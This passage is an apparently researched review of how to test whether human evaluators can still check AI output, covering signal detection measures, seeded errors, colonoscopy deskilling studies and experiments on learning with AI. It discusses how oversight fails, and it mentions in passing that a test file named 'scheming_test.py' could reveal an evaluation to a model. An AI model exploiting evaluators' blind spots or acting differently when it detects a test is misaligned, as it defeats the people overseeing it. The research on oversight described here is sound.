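# Measuring whether humans can still evaluate the outputs of the AI they oversee

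## What is measured when a human evaluator is tested

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a system, check its output, and correct or override it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires the organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they have.

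An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI output is correct, safe or good enough to accept. An organisation can keep its evaluators, procedures and sign-offs long after the evaluators have stopped telling good output from bad, so counting evaluators is a poor way to check whether the safeguard still works. The evaluators have to be tested, and the design of the test determines which kind of failure it can detect.

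### Where human judgement enters AI oversight

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Raters score or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they prefer, so the model also learns the raters' systematic mistakes.

People also judge whether a system is safe enough to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere must do to make this judgement. They can't safely test a powerful system in settings where it could do serious harm, so they run substitute tests. They must then decide how far the results apply to real use, and how much evidence several results provide together when they all rest on the same assumptions.

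Human review of systems in use matters most for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or buying goods. A survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation and 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The person who approves those steps is often the user who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

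Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but a person still makes the final judgement. In critique, a model points to a specific alleged flaw in an output and gives evidence that a person can check. In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct, narrowing the dispute until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge. Task decomposition splits a hard problem into subtasks that people can supervise, then combines the answers. These methods reduce how much a person has to judge, but how much human error each one can tolerate has to be calculated separately.

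### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation weakens the human operators who back it up is older than modern AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is its classic statement. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Both of those tasks depend on skills that the operator used to maintain by running the plant. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be effectively inexperienced again. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need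 a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper is an argument supported by a handful of studies, and it includes no measurements of how fast such skills fade. It remains useful because it separates several problems that later writers often group together as "deskilling".

### Four ways an evaluator can fail

Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a machine takes over the practice that maintained it. To isolate it, researchers have to test the same people without the machine, before and after a period of routine use. A before-and-after comparison found that endoscopists detected less on their own after AI arrived in their clinics, but a simple comparison like this cannot rule out changes in effort or in the mix of cases. Gan and Gan propose giving the tool to teams in a random order, so that teams still waiting for it serve as the comparison.

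**A skill never forms.** Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) calls the same problem among clinicians "never-skilling". Novices have no earlier skill level to fall from, so the way to detect the problem is to randomly assign learners to work with or without AI and later test everyone without it. In a workplace, the problem can go unnoticed for years because experienced staff keep the average score up until they retire.

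An evaluator who has the skill to catch an error may still defer to the AI. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An experiment isolates deference by showing people comparable cases with correct, wrong or no advice, assigned at random. If people solve the cases without advice but fail them with wrong advice, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. The most informative score for deference is the correction rate, the evaluator's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a person who always agrees with it is 95% accurate but has a correction rate of zero.

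**The task can become too hard to judge even if the evaluator's ability has not declined.** Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not adequate for them, a human asked to check those decisions has "an impossible task". To isolate this effect, a study keeps the same evaluators and varies the difficulty of the outputs or the strength of the model that produced them. Another design gives the same outputs to experts and non-experts and measures the difference in their accuracy, called the verification gap. A wide gap means that expertise still helps. If experts' accuracy falls to the level of non-experts, the experts can probably no longer judge the outputs well.

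The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Practice can restore a decayed skill, but it does not help a reviewer who knows the answer and defers anyway. Neither practice nor vigilance will let someone follow a proof that is beyond them. All four causes can be present at once in day-to-day office work, so a falling score there does not show which one is responsible.

### Catch rate, false alarms and sensitivity

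A test of a human reviewer should measure both the catch rate, which is the share of real errors the reviewer detects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. The catch rate alone is a poor measure because a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with language models as the reviewers. The researchers planted errors in restaurant recommendations and varied how elaborately the recommending system described its own checking. The catch rate stayed between 99% and 100% across five models, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the description grew more detailed.

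Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, combines the two rates. Suppose that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Correct outputs scatter around a low average and faulty ones around a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

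d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. The decision threshold is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects. It is separate from d′ and is usually measured by c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is negative for a reviewer who rejects readily and positive for one who rejects only on strong suspicion.

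A reviewer who catches 90% of errors with 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.12. If a year later the same reviewer catches only 70% of errors but false alarms have fallen to 5%, d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. The reviewer still separates good work from bad as well as before, but is less inclined to reject outputs. Had the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, the same fall in catch rate would have lowered d′ to 1.37, a real loss of skill. The table applies the three cases to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error.

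| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 10 | 180 |
| Later, threshold moved | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 30 | 45 |
| Later, skill lost | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 30 | 180 |

Overall accuracy would be badly misleading here. The reviewer whose threshold moved judges 92.5% of outputs correctly, up from 81%, but misses three times as many errors.

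Such shifts are common in real people. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets that were either common (about half of the trials) or rare. When targets were rare, the threshold moved strongly towards "nothing there", by 1.80 on a standardised scale, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 1.80 may be somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an experiment on this effect with numbers close to the worked example. When targets fell from 50% of trials to 10%, people found 40% of them instead of 58%, and correctly dismissed 99.6% of the empty displays instead of 98%. Those averages correspond to a d′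 of roughly 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones.

These are visual searches, and reading code or a legal argument may work differently. If the effect carries over, then as an AI system improves and its errors become rarer, its reviewers could catch a smaller share of them without having lost any skill.

A drifting threshold is still a failure of oversight, because a missed error does the same damage whatever its cause, but it is easier to repair. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label images of blood cells, 20% of them cancerous. Workers received feedback on images with known answers, which were mixed in with the rest. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, even though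 cancerous cells were no more common there than before.

The formula for d′ assumes that an evaluator's suspicion varies as much across correct outputs as across faulty ones. If it doesn't, a change in threshold alone can change d′ and be mistaken for a change in skill. Testing people at several thresholds, for instance by asking how confident they are, shows whether the assumption holds.

### Seeded errors and unaided tests

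Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to know is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes in otherwise verified work to see whether the evaluator finds them. Software engineers have long tested their test suites this way, and Gan and Gan recommend seeding errors wherever natural ones are too rare to supply enough cases.

The catch rate depends on what the testers plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The rate also depends on what counts as a catch. The experts would appear to be a working safeguard if the test counted doubts, but almost no safeguard if it counted corrections. They expressed clearly lower agreement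 with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but they changed their own rating in only 21% of instances when the AI was wrong, against 17% when it was right.

Seeding has two further weaknesses. First, it measures detection of only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, while Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors unlike human ones. Their example is a research agent that names the file for a deception test "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Second, Bainbridge warned in 1983 that if managers artificially increase the rate of machine failure to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting the machine. The blood-cell experiment suggests a milder version of this problem, in which the rate of seeding changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

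The other basic method is the unaided test, which removes the usual AI assistance. Greengrass argues for it because good performance with assistance can conceal a loss of independent ability. However, the unaided test can't detect deference, since the person has no AI advice to defer to. Seeded errors in ordinary assisted work reveal deference but can hide a loss of skill, because the AI may be the one catching the errors. A reviewer who does well alone but badly beside a mistaken AI is deferring to it. If the reviewer does badly in both settings, they lack the skill or the task is too hard.

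Whether unaided ability matters depends on the oversight plan. If people must take over when an automated checker breaks down, the plan relies on their unaided ability, and Gan and Gan calculate how much of it an organisation would have to hold in reserve. In a debate or critique scheme, the human judge is always meant to have assistance, so the relevant test is how the judge performs with it, in cases where it is misleading.

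### What would make a measurement a warning

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough for someone to act before oversight fails. A test of evaluators has to meet four requirements to be a leading indicator.

The measure must change before harm occurs. Accident counts and complaints don't meet this requirement because they record harm that has already happened. An evaluator's score without the AI's help can give early warning, since skill may decline for a long time while the AI still catches the errors, which leaves time to act. Deference leaves no such interval, because a reviewer who accepts a planted mistake today would accept a real one today. A test for deference therefore gives advance warning only if it is run before a real mistake arrives.

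The test must also be precise enough to show a change. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. On the same approximation, two such tests of the reviewer in the example could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.65 or more. They would detect the drop from 2.12 to 1.37, but probably couldn't distinguish a drop to 1.7 from noise. Detecting a change is even harder if the test relies on naturally occurring errors. *The Verification Tax* (2026), which concerns audits of AI models, puts a sharp limit where the number of cases multiplied by the error rate is about one. The same arithmetic applies to tests of people. If one output in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 500 will more often than not contain no errors, in which case the catch rate can't be computed.

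A useful indicator should be hard to score well on without evaluating carefully. Bainbridge observed that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval clicks and hours of evaluator training have the same defect. Satisfaction ratings do too, because AI training on human feedback rewards whatever people approve of, so approval can rise either because the work got better or because its faults became harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that survive such training to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

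Finally, scoring an evaluator requires a trustworthy reference answer, the verdict treated as true. Expert consensus is the usual substitute, but it can be no more accurate than guessing. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 website design specialists predicted which of two versions of a page had won a real trial with customers. They agreed with one another well beyond chance, yet they were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote got 24 of 50 cases correct. Epping and colleagues found a similar problem when students classified blood cells, only 10% of which were cancerous. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more, because voting helps only when the typical voter is right more often than not.

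Reference answers grow scarcer as AI improves. Human experts long supplied them, so a fraud detector, for example, was judged by whether it matched the fraud analysts. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen notes that this stops working once the system outperforms the experts. She also notes that checking takes longer as output gets better, since anyone can see that a gibberish book summary is bad, but judging a coherent one may mean reading the book. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how the standard mathematics tests for language models moved within about five years from school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days. Beyond that point, they argue, people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, verify a proposed answer, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

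Their solution is to have people judge only narrow claims, such as whether a particular counterexample really refutes a particular step. This works where mistakes leave evidence that a person can check locally. An upheld objection proves that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives every objection may still be wrong. This is a serious gap for anyone testing evaluators, because calculating a catch rate requires knowing the total number of real errors, and calculating a false-alarm rate requires outputs known to be correct.

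Seeded errors have the same difficulty, because they must be planted in work that somebody has already verified. Some tasks can be checked independently. Code can be run against a thorough test, and a forecast can be compared with what happens, although that may be too late to warn anyone. For other tasks, the verified work available shifts towards easier material as AI surpasses its evaluators. Tests built on that material can still detect a reviewer whose skill is decaying or who defers to the AI, but they will tend to miss the point at which the real task becomes too hard for the reviewer.

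## Endoscopists after routine use of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them and a laboratory confirms what they were. AI detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Clinics can switch the software off, so researchers can test whether doctors who use it regularly can still find adenomas without it. Doctors need that ability when the software is unavailable and when it fails to mark a polyp.

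*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. The main analysis included only colonoscopies done without AI: 795 from the roughly three months before the centres introduced it, and 648 from a similar period afterwards, when the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

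Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%).

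### What the adenoma detection rate measures

These percentages are adenoma detection rates, the standard measure of how well an endoscopist performs. They matter because a missed adenoma can become a cancer before the next examination. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a review of such measures, describes two landmark studies. In one, patients whose doctors had rates below 20% faced 10 to 12 times the risk of such a cancer. In the other, each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk. If that relationship held here, a six-point fall would mean about 20% more of these cancers. That estimate is probably too simple for the Polish data, where the number of advanced adenomas, the most concerning kind, found per colonoscopy did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

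The catch rate can't be calculated from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. Suppose that 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds one in 70% of those patients, for a detection rate of 28%. The detection rate would fall to 22.4% if the doctor found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who have them, or if the doctor was as good as ever but only 32% of patients had one.

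The rate also can't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a shift in threshold, because it doesn't include false alarms, such as the removal of harmless tissue.

### Did the doctors lose skill?

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but the comparison between the periods before and after the AI was introduced was not randomised. After the introduction, the date determined whether the AI was on, so patients examined with and without it should have been similar. No such rule determined which patients were examined in autumn 2021 and which the following winter, so those two groups may have differed.

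The later patients were slightly younger and included more men (45% instead of 38%). Adenomas are more common in men and less common in younger people, but adjusting for age and sex left the odds ratio almost unchanged. The reason for the examination is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after, and the adjustment only separated patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else. Detection rates can vary widely with the reason. In a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those examined for symptoms.

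The mix of patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres filled the empty screening slots with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, not the screening ones they replaced, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

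If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were tired, detection should have fallen on AI days too. It was lower on those days (25.3%) than before AI was introduced (28.4%), even though a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raised detection by about 8 points on average. After adjustment, that drop could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02). The difference between days with and without AI after the introduction could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval on the raw counts runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. The data therefore can't show whether detection fell only when doctors worked without AI or on AI days as well.

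The fall was also very uneven across doctors and centres. Among the five female doctors, the rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. At the centre with the highest rate, it fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the centre with the lowest it fell by less than a percentage point. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with higher rates. It would explain the average fall only if the whole group's rate had been unusually high that autumn.

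Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have made less effort rather than lost skill. They knew when the software was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to such support become less motivated and focused without it. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The study had no data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out), which might have revealed a more hurried search.

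### The published correspondence

A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the paper the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Letters to the journal focused more on what the fall meant and how hospitals should respond.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They distinguish this gradual change from automation bias, a lapse of judgement in the moment. They consider reallocation unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They therefore recommend measuring performance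 separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work without it.

If doctors' attention had moved elsewhere, another part of their work should have improved. The Polish figures show no such gain, but they don't include how thoroughly doctors exposed the bowel lining, so the idea remains untested.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, cited an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the bowel lining when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov took this to mean that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching systematically. They also noted that sessile serrated lesions can lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas and do not count towards the detection rate.

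In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of unaided detection

The critical narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Other studies have looked for deskilling in colonoscopy and not found it, although their designs differ in important ways.

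Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 304 of 1,075 patients (28.3%) before AI and in 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) after it was removed. Three of them improved and three got worse. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after AI was removed was not significantly different from their rate before it was introduced.

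For the experienced doctors, the raw counts give a 95% interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a lasting fall of six points is unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline limited to the smallest ones. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

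Timing may also explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit either a change of habit or a weakened skill that returns after some practice. The Polish situation is more relevant to a clinic whose software suddenly fails, because its doctors would have had no time to readjust.

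A Japanese study came closer to those conditions and lasted much longer. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI and 2,356 done without it, matched for patient characteristics. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each result departs from what is expected, so a persistent change shows up as a steady drift up or down. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. It improved among doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% and showed no significant change among those who had started lower.

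*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called the result reassuring but noted that the study came from a single centre and that its researchers included developers of the AI system. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so general improvement over three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same data. Doctors working without AI had found 31 invasive cancers, while those working with it had found 16. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. They thought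 the two sets of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. If so, similar differences could also have affected the detection rates. The Japanese group concluded that existing studies of deskilling vary too much in period, population and method to settle whether it occurs.

Henry and East also argue that the detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. AI can raise the rate by highlighting tiny adenomas, without making the doctor more careful. A rate achieved with AI may therefore be a poor measure of how careful the doctor is, which is a good reason to record the unaided rate separately.

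A separate question is whether people who train with AI acquire the skill at all. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, once they were working independently. Those trained with AI had a detection rate 5.3 points higher. The comparison covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so differences between a few individuals could explain the result.

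### Did earlier trials overstate the benefit of AI?

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, has pointed out with Budzyń and colleagues that a loss of skill could also bias randomised trials of AI. These trials compare colonoscopies done with and without AI. If the doctors in the unaided group use AI on other days, and this makes them worse on their own, the trial will overstate the benefit of AI.

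The Polish figures illustrate the problem. A trial that began after the software arrived would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it, and found a gain of about 3 points. But the AI-assisted figure is also about 3 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced. This doesn't prove that earlier trials were biased, because a change in patients could have lowered both of the later figures.

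A better test needs doctors who were not given the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports such a test in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals, where researchers randomly selected which facilities received the devices first. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that had the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. AI therefore seems to bring a real benefit, about 5 percentage points here, that a weakened comparison group can't explain. The study doesn't test deskilling, because its records don't show which procedures used the AI.

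A German randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, also does not support Mori's suspicion. Its highly experienced doctors detected more adenomas without AI than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, and the software brought no additional benefit. However, a comparison with a planning assumption is much weaker evidence than a comparison with the same doctors' earlier results. Trials could test Mori's suspicion directly by recording each doctor's detection rate before any exposure to AI.

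### How many colonoscopies a warning takes

A clinic that wanted to detect a fall like the Polish one could estimate the number of procedures it needs with the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of procedures in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, n is 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036, or about 820. Each period needs somewhat more procedures if some doctors decline more than others.

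The 19 Polish doctors together performed 795 procedures in the first period, close to the required 820, but each averaged only about 42. At that pace, one doctor would need nearly five years to reach 820 before AI was introduced, and nearly five more afterward. With 42 patients, a doctor whose true rate is 28.4% could record anything from about 15% to 42% by chance. If that doctor's true rate then fell by six points, comparing two periods of 42 patients each would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the drop. Commenting on the study, a gastroenterologist told The Hospitalist that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset.

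*Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators*, a Romanian study, recommends at least 300 consecutive colonoscopies to calculate one doctor's rate correctly. Even comparing two blocks of 300 would detect a six-point fall only about 40% of the time. A running total like the one in the Japanese study can reveal a fall sooner because the clinic doesn't have to wait for a fixed period to end. Even if the clinic knew the doctor's earlier rate exactly, a sequential test with similar error rates would need about 260 procedures on average, or a year and a half of work at the Polish pace. The detection rate can therefore give a timely warning about a group of doctors but not about an individual. Requiring recent practice, as aviation rules do for pilots, avoids waiting for a measurable decline in each doctor.

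Finding out whether AI caused a group's decline takes even more data. The control facilities in the American study had not received the devices, yet they had a 0.7-point fall, which was statistically clear because it was measured across more than 227,000 colonoscopies. A clinic looking only at its own figures could mistake a similar drift for deskilling. A comparison group that doesn't use AI solves this problem, but detecting the same six-point effect then takes about 1,700 procedures in each group in each period, or roughly 6,800 in total instead of 1,640.

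A clinic can use the unaided detection rate to spot the risk of cancers that would otherwise appear years later, early enough to restore practice or re-examine patients. By the time the rate drops, though, doctors have already missed adenomas. The clinic also has to measure its baseline before introducing the software, and it can have a comparison group only while some doctors still work without it. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the Veterans Health Administration has used the study's results in deciding to buy the devices for all of its facilities. He still considers it an open question whether they will weaken experienced doctors' ability to find polyps on their own.

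## Programmers and students who learn with AI

The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience before their clinics installed AI, but someone who trains for a job with AI from the first day may never learn to check the work. Several experiments have randomly assigned learners to work with or without AI and then tested everyone without it, but few tested whether people could find a fault in someone else's work.

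### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that run several tasks at once. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming exercises. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

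The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. Its chart shows the latter nearer 65%, which is more consistent with the 4.15-point difference. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be small or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

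The gap was widest on debugging questions, which required people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned to do this by making mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary how many errors people encountered. The breakdown by question type was also exploratory, because Shen and Tamkin had not registered it in advance.

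Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
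| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People chose their own approach, so those in the top three rows may already have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny. Still, the group with the lowest score was slow and asked many questions, which suggests that spending time with the assistant was not enough for people to learn. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference either.

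The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which edit the code directly and require less thought from the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand the code they have just produced with AI. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot restricted to short, generic examples. The agent users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Chatbot users who knew more about web programming beforehand built better games. For agent users, prior knowledge made no clear difference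 to the game, though it still predicted how well they understood the code. An employer looking only at finished work would therefore struggle to tell which agent users could check it.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions. Some had a chatbot that already had the problem and could give the answer on request. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

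| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the chatbot could pass that threshold by copying its answers. This rule excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short unaided test at the start, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap remained statistically significant,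 but the difference in skipping did not.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People sorted themselves into these groups too, so the results don't show that hints are harmless. The few who reported not using the chatbot at all solved 89%, compared with 77% among people who never had one, even though both groups had worked unaided. The groups must have differed in ability or motivation, despite their similar scores on the easy opening test.

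Ten minutes is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions. The AI group had missed some practice, and some of its members had become less willing to try. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved, and wrong answers for the rest. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people with more at stake might persist longer. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the chatbot, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The result is a reason to worry that AI use could make evaluators less willing to do careful checking, which is tedious, but it is weak evidence about whether people fail to acquire a skill over years.

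### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics classes

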